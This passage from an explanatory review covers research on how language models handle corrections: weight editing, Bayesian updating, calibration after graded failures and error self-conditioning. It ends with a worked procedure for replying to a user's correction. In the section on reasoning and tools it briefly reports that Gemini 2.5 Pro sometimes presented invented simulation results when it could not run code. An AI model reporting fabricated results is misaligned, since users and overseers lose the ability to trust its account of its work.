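Other consequences are less clear. Siblings usually have the same father, but the model may have Paul recorded as Anna's father and Luis as Ben's. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, point out that either father could change, since Paul may have adopted Ben or Luis may have adopted Anna. The new fact gives no reason to prefer either change.

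They also found a flaw in the benchmark. Its answers come from a public knowledge base, so a model can use the new fact correctly and still be marked wrong. If a model learns that someone studied at a certain university, but already placed that university in the wrong city, it will also give the wrong city for where the person studied.

### Corrections in the weights

Developers can make a correction permanent by editing the model's weights. ROME, a widely used method, changes one middle layer so that a prompt such as "Anna Holt's brother is" produces the new answer. AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect other knowledge.

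In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. On average, the edits updated 62.5% of the connected facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. GLAME, the best method on both measures, still disturbed 54%. The disturbance figures may understate the damage. A fact counted as disturbed only if the model had it right before the edit and wrong afterwards, but the percentages are of all the facts that should have stayed the same, including any the model never knew.

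A correction reaches some of its consequences much more often than others. When Dong and colleagues used MEMIT, a relative of ROME, to edit Llama-3-8B, the model correctly answered 75.7% of questions that used another name for the subject, 34.3% of those that required combining the new fact with another one, and 18.6% of those that tested logical generalisation.

Their own method works out the consequences before editing. It takes rules from a knowledge base, such as "a person's mother is the father's spouse", has the model apply them to the new fact, and writes all the resulting facts into the weights together. This raised logical generalisation to 58.7% but lowered the share of original edits that succeeded from 99.8% to 90.0%. The rule about mothers also has plenty of exceptions, so the method can write a likely consequence into the weights as fact when it is false.

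Results from different papers are hard to compare. In Huang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit disturbed 71% of the facts it should have left alone. *SUIT* (2025), which defines preserved facts differently, gives AlphaEdit a perfect score for keeping facts such as Anna's other siblings and 60% for keeping other facts about the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that RippleEdits scores cover only the edits that took hold. In its own tests, each score covered between 18 and 99 edits.

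Weight edits can also disturb facts with no logical connection to the edited one. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared how three models represented pairs of facts internally, then edited one fact in each pair and measured the effect on the other. The effect tended to be larger when the representations were more similar, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise such correlations. The result still suggests that a weight edit spreads to facts the model represents similarly, which may not be the facts that came from the same bad source.

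### Corrections in the prompt

Unlike a weight edit, a user's correction appears in the prompt, where the model can combine it with its existing knowledge. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting the new fact in the prompt beat three weight-editing methods in the original RippleEdits tests.

Singh (2026) found the same in a more careful comparison for *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, which used the same 100 changes for every method and checked that each one had taken hold. The scores run from 0 to 1:

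| Method | GPT-J 6B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| WISE (edits a separate memory) | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| INLAY (Singh's own method) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| No change | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On Qwen, ROME did no better than leaving the model unedited. Putting the fact in the prompt worked best on both models but still scored below one half. Both models are small and have no reasoning mode, so current assistants may well do much better.

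A system also has to recognise when a correction is irrelevant. In Singh's first attempt at questions that need a chain of two or three facts, the system looked for a stored correction at every step and stopped when it found none, even though most of the chains contained only one changed fact. It got 5.0% of the questions right, compared with 22.5% for a simpler system that answered in one step. Once it could use the model's ordinary knowledge for the unchanged steps, it got 47.5%.

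Many benchmarks can't detect a correction that spreads too far. Singh tried every available response to 1,689 questions from three popular datasets, including ignoring the correction and answering from the model's own knowledge. Ignoring it was never the only response that worked, because every question asked for something the correction had changed. Always applying the correction therefore did exactly as well as choosing the best response to each question. When Singh withheld the relevant correction for half of the questions, choosing the best response did 4.2 percentage points better than always applying a correction. RippleEdits is more useful here because it includes questions whose answers should stay the same.

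### Likely consequences

Often a correction makes another fact more or less likely without settling it. Suppose a model is 90% sure that someone went to a school of architecture and gives a business school the other 10%. If 70% of the architecture graduates and 5% of the business graduates become architects, the chance that this person is an architect is

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635

If a correction raises the model's probability for the business school to 95%, the chance falls to about 8%. If a weaker source only makes the two schools equally likely, the chance falls to about 38%.

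In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues tested whether a language model makes such changes. They generated a large set of statements about an imaginary world, based on data about real people and places. In this world, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. They trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on these statements and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data.

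The Bayesian model learns by counting. Each statement that a person went to a certain school counts as one observation, and the model estimates how likely each occupation is from other people who went to that school. A correction counts as 1,000 observations, or as the smallest number that makes the new fact at least 95% likely. The Bayesian model then calculates what the other probabilities should be, as in the architect example. These probabilities are the standard for the language model after a weight edit.

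After the edits, the language model's answer about the corrected fact always matched the Bayesian model's most likely answer. But where a connected answer should have changed too, the match rate for that answer fell from 97% before the edit to 1% afterwards. In one example, changing a woman's university should have changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", but the language model didn't make the second change. The average gap between the two models' probabilities for these connected facts grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

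Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on a tiny model, and they note that a larger model might do better. Their result is also not evidence about corrections made in a conversation.

Answers about other people hardly changed, which counts as a success because the Bayesian model treats each person's record separately. However, if everyone's school had come from the same alumni directory, learning that one entry was wrong should cast doubt on the rest. The benchmark can't represent this. Hase and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model as a possible extension, but they would use it to share evidence between similar groups, such as Harvard and Yale graduates.

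### When the right change is undefined

Outside an artificial world, there is often no agreed answer to how much a connected belief should change. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the new fact alone doesn't determine how likely each option is. Similarly, learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Editing datasets usually leave out who supplied the new fact and on what evidence, which both affect how far to trust it.

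A test of GPT-4o shows how much depends on the assumed model. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built *AUTODISCOVERY*, a system that looks for surprising findings in scientific data. In a February 2026 update, they describe asking GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan. Its belief, measured by how often it answered "true", was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 contradicting it, its belief fell to 0.51. They concluded that GPT-4o had ignored its prior.

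Their alternative pools the answers from before and after the new facts with equal weight, which gives 0.74. This is roughly halfway between the two figures, and it would be halfway whether the model had seen 50 facts or five. Other assumptions lead to very different results:

| Assumption | Belief after 25 facts on each side |
|---|---|
| The facts are equally strong and independent evidence on a yes-or-no question | 0.96 |
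| The belief is an expected share of supporting facts, with a prior strength of 50 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a prior strength of 1 | 0.51 |

The claim about health is either true or false, so the assumption in the top row seems closest. The evidence on the two sides then cancels out, like red and blue chips drawn from a bag, and GPT-4o should hardly have changed its estimate. By that standard, 0.74 is also much too low. Yet 0.51 would be exactly right for someone whose prior carried only as much weight as a single observation. This is only one hypothesis and one old model, but it illustrates why "the new evidence swamped the prior" isn't enough to show that a model over-updated.

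### Coin flips and favourite authors

Coin flips avoid most of this ambiguity because anyone can calculate the right update. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open models to predict the next flip. All of them initially expected heads too often. Telling models without instruction training that a coin was biased had little effect, and they kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing models actual flips worked much better. Three flips clearly improved the predictions, although even 100 didn't remove the error completely.

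The models gave recent coin flips more weight than older ones. Gupta and colleagues described this with a discount factor γ, which multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence at each new flip. With γ at 1, every flip counts equally. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. Because the total weight of the evidence can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), Llama-3.1-8B behaved as if it had never seen more than about eight flips, and the instruction-trained version as if it had never seen more than about two.

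Some discounting of earlier flips was sensible because the coin's bias changed halfway through the sequence. The same discounting would be a problem when a user corrects a list of city populations, where a correction from ten minutes ago is as informative as the latest one. If models treat corrections like coin flips, their estimates for the other cities will depend mostly on the last error the user mentioned.

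In a test with more ordinary text, models updated too little. For *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured, for example, how likely a model thought it was that a speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker said "I prefer reading social observers". They also measured how likely the model thought that remark was from a fan of each author. By Bayes' rule, these probabilities should fit together:

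odds after the remark = odds before × (chance of the remark from an Austen fan / chance from a Shakespeare fan)

The models usually adjusted their probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough. On a logarithmic scale, they moved 30% to 48% as far as their own probabilities implied they should. A remark that should have made the odds ten times as high made them only two to three times as high. Noise in the measured chances of the remark may account for part of this shortfall, because it would make the models seem less responsive than they are.

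Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule. The correlation between the updates they made and the ones they should have made rose from about 0.5 in the smallest model to 0.74 in the best, which had 14 billion parameters. Both teams tested Pythia models, but Gupta and colleagues found no such benefit from size, probably because the teams measured different things. Gupta and colleagues compared each prediction with the coin's true bias, so a bad starting guess counted against a model. Imran and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change implied by the model's own probabilities, so a model could start with an odd prior, move less than half as far as it should, and still get a high correlation.

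GPT-4o's large drop on the health question is also consistent with the small updates about authors. GPT-4o had 50 facts about a scientific claim to respond to, while the models Imran and colleagues tested read one vague remark and had not been trained as assistants.

### What reasoning and tools change

None of these models worked through the problem before answering, which matters a great deal. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models with and without reasoning on two tasks. One was a game of Twenty Questions about animals. The other, ProteinWorld, had eight invented classes of protein and six experiments that could help tell them apart. Its prompt gave the starting probabilities and everything needed to calculate how likely each result was for each class.

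Without reasoning, all five models in the main tests updated poorly on both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked the right class but were far too sure of it or not sure enough. Models may have looked better in the coin test because predicting the next flip is much closer to what they do in training than calculating eight probabilities at once.

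With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it became nearly exact on the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian. The remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own judgment of how well each answer fitted each animal for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the answer, so it required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but it sometimes reported invented simulation results when it couldn't run code. When Filbry and colleagues let it use Python, it wrote and ran a proper simulation and came close to the ideal answer.

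They also checked whether models' probabilities for future events were consistent. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When related questions were asked in separate chats, the answers usually broke such rules in more than half of the cases. When the questions were asked in one chat, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma in one case out of 30. Someone testing whether a correction has reached a related probability should therefore ask for both probabilities in the same chat, or ordinary inconsistency between chats may look like a failure to update.

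Reasoning and code can fix the calculation, but ProteinWorld also supplied the probabilities used in it. A user who corrects Northport's population doesn't say how likely an old census is or how correlated the errors are.

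## What happens to a model's other answers after it is shown its errors?

One wrong answer is weak evidence of how often a model is wrong, but a run of graded answers is much better evidence. A model that has just failed four of eight coding tasks should expect to fail several of the next eight, even if it can't tell what went wrong. Some researchers have tested this by leaving a model's graded attempts in the conversation and asking how sure it is about the next one. Others have left errors in the conversation and measured whether later answers got worse. Past errors often justify lower confidence, but they never justify lower accuracy, because the model knows as much as it did before.

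### Nine coding contracts

The most direct test of confidence is in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), where language models played the role of a freelance programmer. In each trial, a model received nine contracts one after another, each for a short Python function. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for faulty code. For each contract, the model first stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed the tests. All of this stayed in the conversation when the model moved on to the next contract.

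The tasks came from a pool of 271 that every model had solved in advance and a pool of 193 that every model had failed. There are 512 ways to fill nine places from two pools, and the researchers ran each one once. Every contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had happened on the earlier ones. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and so would one that declined every contract. A model that could always tell the two kinds of task apart would average $0.50 per contract.

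The models weren't told that half the tasks were solvable and started out too confident, so they had to learn their general success rate from their failures.

None of the models fully learned from its errors. By the ninth contract, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its stated confidence or the share of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated confidence only slightly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose.

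Sonnet 3.5 made money because it began to decline the tasks it was less sure of, not because it got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others, for example, earns an average of $0.20 per offer.

Barkan and colleagues found that each model roughly followed a threshold, accepting a contract when its stated chance of success was above a certain level. If many of a model's estimates were just above its threshold, a small fall in confidence could have caused the large fall in acceptances. The models also behaved as if they disliked risk, since they rejected some contracts they rated above 50%, which someone who only wanted to maximise average profit would accept. The large fall may also have occurred because Sonnet 3.5's decisions reflected more doubt than the percentages it stated.

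The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make larger profits, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. But the researchers had made this easy by telling every model at the start that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident" and that it should then be more careful. A model could become choosier by following this instruction, without inferring anything from its results. That makes it more surprising that GPT-4.1 changed so little.

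### How much should eight results count?

Barkan and colleagues didn't calculate how far confidence should have fallen. The beta-binomial model, which treats a prior belief as an imaginary record of earlier answers, gives a rough estimate. Suppose a learner starts 90% confident (an invented figure), accepts the first eight contracts and succeeds at four of them.

| Prior strength | Confidence before the ninth contract |
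|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 87% |

All three learners are still overconfident after eight contracts, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that a model under-updated. But a learner would need a very strong prior to change as little as GPT-4.1 did, and there was little reason to have one. The researchers had warned the models that some of the contracts were very challenging, which should have left them unsure of their success rate. GPT-4.1 therefore probably under-updated, although this conclusion depends on the prior.

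A model that declines contracts has less to learn from, because it gets no result for work it turns down. If the learner with a prior strength of 10 had accepted four of the eight contracts and succeeded at two, its confidence would be 79% instead of 72%. This could partly explain why Sonnet 3.5's stated confidence fell so little.

The models in this experiment are old. Its version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from October 2024, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the newest two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, from autumn 2025. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its confidence. Current models may well learn faster from their failures. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average.

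In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models longer software tasks and asked for a new confidence estimate after every action, up to 70 times per task. Some of these models could reason at length. Nobody graded the work along the way, so the models had to recognise signs of trouble themselves. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

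### Feedback that lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models remember which words in a conversation were their own. They gave six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families a list of word pairs. For some pairs the researchers supplied both words, and for others the model made up the second. Later in the same conversation, the model had to identify who had supplied each second word and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the 4,800 conversations, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right.

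Models that received feedback were less confident. Their odds of giving a higher rating rather than a lower one were 14% smaller (odds ratio 0.86). A model that would otherwise have given a rating of 5 or 6 half the time would do so 46% of the time. The effect was considerably larger in longer conversations and for words the models had made up.

Average accuracy was about 57% with or without feedback because two opposite changes cancelled out. With feedback, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on words the researchers had supplied and rose from 38% to 57% on words the model had made up.

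The models lost about as much confidence in their right answers as in their wrong ones. Without feedback, they rated their right answers 0.06 points higher than their wrong ones on the six-point scale, and with feedback, they rated their right answers 0.06 points lower. Both differences are tiny, so confidence was almost useless for finding the errors.

A model should lose confidence in all its answers if it can't tell the good ones from the bad ones and learns that it's wrong more often than it thought. But a rating of 4 out of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so we can't tell whether these models became too doubtful or not doubtful enough. The feedback also included both "right" and "wrong" verdicts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a correction.

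### Confidence as a trait of the model

Confidence ratings depended far more on which model was answering than on whether it had received feedback. The odds of a high rating were 40 times greater for the most confident of the six models than for the least confident.

Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found something similar in newer models. She showed them three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The models often attributed the boy's formal, cautious answer to one of the adults.

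| Model | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | +0.02 |

Average confidence differed by up to 26 points between models, but its correlation with correctness was weak in all of them and often negative. The test used only three texts, so a model that misread one would be wrong about it repeatedly, and these correlations may not hold for other questions. On some tasks, such as spotting fake faces, a frontier model's confidence has matched its accuracy almost perfectly.

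Models are more confident in their own answers, even some they would reject from a user. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models gave a group of wrong answers a probability close to zero when a user had proposed them, but up to 60% when the answers were presented as their own.

If confidence is partly a habit, comparing two models' confidence after a correction reveals little, so it's better to compare each model's confidence before and after the correction. Even that comparison can mislead, because the added conversation may itself raise confidence and hide a fall caused by the errors in it. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models were more confident on average in the same partial solution when the prompt contained additional context.

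Lee also revealed the true writers at the end of most sessions and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet when it saw the texts without any background information, it was the least accurate of the six models, at 23%, and the most confident. Each session started afresh, so this doesn't mean that it failed to learn from the reveal. Lee didn't ask the models to try again in the same session, but she suggests this as a next step. Still, DeepSeek's result is a reason not to treat an eloquent admission of error as evidence that a model's other answers are sound.

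### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's past errors can make its later answers worse, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly.

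The researchers then replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on the hundredth turn. They counted an answer as right if the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later answer count as wrong.

Accuracy on the hundredth turn fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Very large models that answered without reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell when it contained some. So the length of the conversation wasn't the only problem.

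Even a small rise in the error rate matters in a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 98%, it has an even chance of completing only about 34. Both figures are based on a constant error rate, so self-conditioning would shorten the run further.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier errors no longer lowered their accuracy. It stayed about the same on the hundredth turn even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to answer correctly rather than produce whatever text is likely to come next. Earlier errors may also have had less influence because the models didn't have access to their reasoning from previous turns, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers.

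The researchers also looked for this pattern in AI agents' failures on more realistic tasks than adding, in which the agents searched for information, shopped online or did chores in a simulated home. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it's often unclear which step was the first mistake.

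### A wrong draft of the same answer

Reasoning offers less protection when the earlier error is an attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight sets of mathematics, science, coding and puzzle questions, both alone and with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. Although the models were told to check these drafts before writing their own solution, the drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

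The table averages the results on 60 problems from four mathematics competitions. The researchers chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't.

| Model | Problem alone | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

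The best models lost only two or three points, and newer models have since come out. The problem may therefore be small in current frontier models, at least in competition mathematics, the only subject in which Cheng and colleagues tested proprietary models.

A simpler set-up produced much larger losses in models closer to the frontier than GPT-OSS-20B. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question, inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and asked the same question again. They repeated this up to ten times without anyone objecting to the answer. After five repetitions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. A single wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy slightly more, by 45% and 39%. The coding problems were ones that each model had failed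 on its first try, so the losses may differ on problems it can usually solve.

In three small open models, accuracy fell by between 10% and 42% after one mistake and by between 24% and 62% after five. On hard science questions with four options, researchers showed seven open models the same wrong answer ten times. When the models then answered wrongly, they repeated that answer at least 75% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong option at random. The researchers had chosen the repeated answer at random, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake the model was likely to make. A model's initial accuracy on a question also hardly predicted whether it would resist the wrong answer.

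Seeing the mistake made the models' answers more uniform. When Gemma 2 9B answered each of 50 questions 50 times, its choices varied at first. After seeing a wrong answer repeated ten times, it chose the same option every time it answered a given question. Repeated sampling would therefore make the model look certain even though its accuracy had dropped.

### Does the model just continue a text full of errors?

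Language models first learn to predict text, and a text that contains mistakes is more likely to contain others. Suppose 5% of texts come from careless writers, who get 30% of their answers wrong, and the rest from careful writers, who get 1% wrong. The first answer in a text has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, there is a 61% chance that the writer is careless, and the chance that the next answer is wrong rises to 19%.

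This is a small hierarchical model, and an assistant should reason about its own errors in much the same way. It should use the higher error rate to lower its confidence, while still giving the best answer it can. A system that only predicts likely text would instead make mistakes at the higher rate.

Sinha and colleagues favour an explanation like this, and their results fit it well. Accuracy falls as errors make up more of the history, and using a larger model doesn't help, since larger models are also better at continuing a text the way it began. This explanation would also account for why reasoning helps, if the training for reasoning rewards right answers over likely ones.

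Cheng and colleagues tested models in the Game of 24, where the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without one. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain this resemblance, because a model that had only become more careless would make more mistakes of all kinds, not particularly ones like the draft's. The models also seem to have reused part of the draft's approach.

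Models also repeat material that isn't wrong. Nam and colleagues found that a correct sample solution in the conversation often made a model's later solutions less varied. On controversial questions, where neither side counts as an error, models reversed their usual position in 28% of answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier response, and in 18% when the user held that view.

These explanations have different implications for related estimates. An assistant that gave the wrong population for Northport can't answer a question about Eastfield by repeating that figure, but it could reuse a faulty method, such as applying an outdated growth rate. If the experiments with reasoning models carry over, letting the assistant reason first should keep it from becoming generally careless but might not stop it from reusing the method.

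### Does it help to label the errors?

Sinha and Nam and their colleagues did not label the errors they inserted in their studies, so a model had to notice them itself. A user who corrects an assistant at least points out the error.

When Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with prompts that labeled the draft as wrong and warned against copying it, most models still did much worse than with no draft. The exception was a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, perhaps because learning that one option is wrong makes the question easier.

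They also looked separately at attempts in which a model had itself concluded that the draft was wrong. In these attempts, Nemotron models partly or fully recovered, and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B didn't recover, so a model can correctly reject a solution and still be influenced by it. On one set of competition problems, it got 29% of these attempts right, compared with 52% when it had never seen the draft.

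Feedback on each answer had mixed effects in the word-pair experiment too. Ranjan and colleagues found that it multiplied the odds of an error by 3.7 when models copied words they had just received. Llama 3.3 70B got better at recognising its own words, at least in the shorter conversations. After feedback, Gemma 3 12B tended to attribute its own words to the user and the user's words to itself.

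Labelled failures made Claude Sonnet 3.5 more selective about coding contracts, so they can produce useful doubt. They are less reliable at preventing repeated mistakes, but most of these labels only told the model that an answer was wrong. Correcting a model with a census figure for Northport also gives it the right answer, which might help more. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved performance, though they didn't test a wrong draft followed by its correction.

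### Related and unrelated questions

None of these experiments varied how closely the later question was related to the one the model got wrong, and it's hard to find a published experiment that does. The coding contracts were all short Python tasks, the adding task was the same on every turn, and the wrong drafts were attempts at the same problem. So the experiments can't show whether a model limits its doubt to answers that might share the error.

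Suppose two assistants each give 90% confidence to 20 answers, and both are shown that another answer was wrong. Ten of the 20 have an error correlation of 0.2 with the wrong answer, and the other ten are unrelated to it. The first assistant correctly lowers its confidence to 72% on the related answers and keeps it at 90% on the rest. The second lowers its confidence to 81% on all 20. Both average 81%, so measuring only average confidence can't distinguish them. These experiments also didn't test whether correcting one numerical estimate moves another in the right direction.

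Some researchers have come closer to this by showing models graded answers to similar questions. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) record a model's past attempts, its confidence in each and the outcome. For each new task, their system finds the 50 most similar attempts in which the model was about as confident as it is now, and calculates how many succeeded. It then shows the model these attempts and asks it to identify any recurring mistake and restate its confidence. The final estimate is the average of the restated confidence and the past success rate.

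The system learns from the graded attempts what counts as similar, so it picks tasks that tend to fail for the same reasons instead of tasks that only share a topic. In tests with four models on nine benchmarks, it separated right from wrong answers at least as well as asking each question ten times and checking for agreement in 23 of 24 comparisons. Its confidence was also much closer to the models' actual accuracy.

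A record from a different benchmark usually worked almost as well as one from the same benchmark. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning how overconfident a model is in general, and less from using records from closely related tasks. A record from another model was also usually good enough, except where the two models made different errors.

Models may need such records because they have little inside information about their own reliability. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would get a question right. Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's results about as well as Llama did, and Llama was no better at predicting its own results than Qwen was at predicting Qwen's (77.6% against 78.2%).

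They then asked two Qwen3 models to judge answers by Llama 3.1 8B, with or without five similar answers and their grades in the prompt. The examples reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16 to 10 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model, but didn't help the 8-billion-parameter one. So a larger model can learn something from graded examples in its context. But in both studies a separate program had picked out the similar answers. A model in conversation would have to work out that an error about Northport matters for Eastfield but probably not for the length of a river.

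## What should an assistant do after being corrected?

An assistant usually can't find out why it got Northport wrong, but it can list the plausible causes and consider which other answers each would affect.

### A procedure

After a user corrects one of its figures, the assistant should:

1. Judge the correction. A census table deserves more trust than a number the user half remembers. The less reliable the source, the less the corrected figure should move, and the less any related estimate should move with it.
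2. Name the likely causes, such as old data, a different definition or a slip of memory. The size and direction of the error may help to tell them apart.
3. Recompute whatever follows from the figure, such as totals, ratios and rankings.
4. Shift the estimates that probably share the cause, by the fraction ρ of the error.
5. Widen the ranges, or lower the confidence, on answers that share only the assistant's general unreliability on the subject.
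6. Check a second item if that is cheap.
7. Tell the user what it has left unchanged, and why.

An assistant that can search the web should usually just look up the other nine cities. The procedure then mainly helps it decide what else to look up. The procedure matters more for forecasts and rough estimates, where there is often nothing to look up.

The best second item to check is one for which the likely causes of the error imply different values. If the assistant suspects either an old census or a slip about Northport alone, checking any other city in the country can help tell them apart. If it suspects that the user's table counts whole metropolitan areas, it can ask the user. Under the shared-bias model with ρ at 0.5, a second census figure hardly narrows the range for any one of the remaining cities, but it cuts the standard deviation of the ten-city total from about 352,000 to 271,000.

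### Three replies to the same correction

Suppose the user asked for the populations of the ten cities and the river each one stands on. The user now writes that a census table gives Northport 600,000 people, not 500,000. An assistant that spreads the correction too little might reply:

> You're right, Northport has 600,000 people. I've updated the list, and the total for the ten cities is now 5.1 million.

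The addition is correct, but the user gets no hint that the other nine figures may also be too low. An assistant that spreads doubt too far might reply:

> I'm sorry about that mistake. My information on this country clearly can't be trusted, so I wouldn't rely on any of the populations or rivers I gave you. I recommend checking everything with the national statistics office.

This leaves the user with nothing to work with. The nine figures may be 10% or 20% too low, which is still good enough for many purposes, and a wrong population is little reason to doubt the name of a river. A proportionate reply would be:

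> Thanks, I've changed Northport to 600,000, so its 1,500 hospital beds now come to 2.5 per 1,000 people. My figure may have come from an older census, in which case the other nine are probably too low as well. My best guess is that they should be about 10% higher, which puts the total at about 5.55 million and Eastfield at 605,000. Anything from 470,000 to 740,000 is plausible for Eastfield, so I can no longer tell whether it or Northport is bigger. I haven't changed the rivers because they don't depend on population data. Does your table have a figure for Eastfield, and does it include the suburbs?

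The 10% assumes that the shared bias and the errors specific to each city are about equally large. The user's answer to the last question could change the list again. If the table gives Eastfield 660,000 people, the remaining eight cities should be 13.3% above their original values, or 6.7% above if it gives 550,000. If the table includes the suburbs, the assistant should restore the original figures and explain that the two sources measure different things.

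Someone who only wanted a rough idea of the country's cities would find this reply too long. A shorter version could say that Northport's population is now 600,000, that the other population figures are probably about 10% too low, and that the information about rivers isn't affected.

### What the two mistakes cost

The harm from too much doubt is easiest to compare with the harm from too little when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the user finds that the assistant named the wrong river for Northport. The assistant also named rivers for the other nine cities and answered ten unrelated chemistry questions, and it was 90% sure of each answer. With a prior strength of 10, the chance that any one of the other rivers is wrong rises from 10% to 18%, while the chance that any one of the chemistry answers is wrong stays at 10%.

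Suppose checking an answer costs $5 and relying on a wrong one costs $40. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when the chance of an error is above 5/40, or 12.5%. The user should therefore check the nine other rivers but not the chemistry. If the assistant doesn't mention those rivers, the user checks nothing and can expect to lose about $65 on them, compared with $45 for checking all nine. If the assistant casts doubt on everything, the user also spends $50 checking the chemistry to avoid an expected loss of $40. Users who get the same warning after every error may also learn to ignore it.

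When a mistake would be more expensive, more answers are worth checking:

| Cost of relying on a wrong answer | Check if the chance of an error is above | Other rivers (18%) | Chemistry (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | Leave | Leave |
| $40 | 12.5% | Check | Leave |
| $400 | 1.25% | Check | Check |

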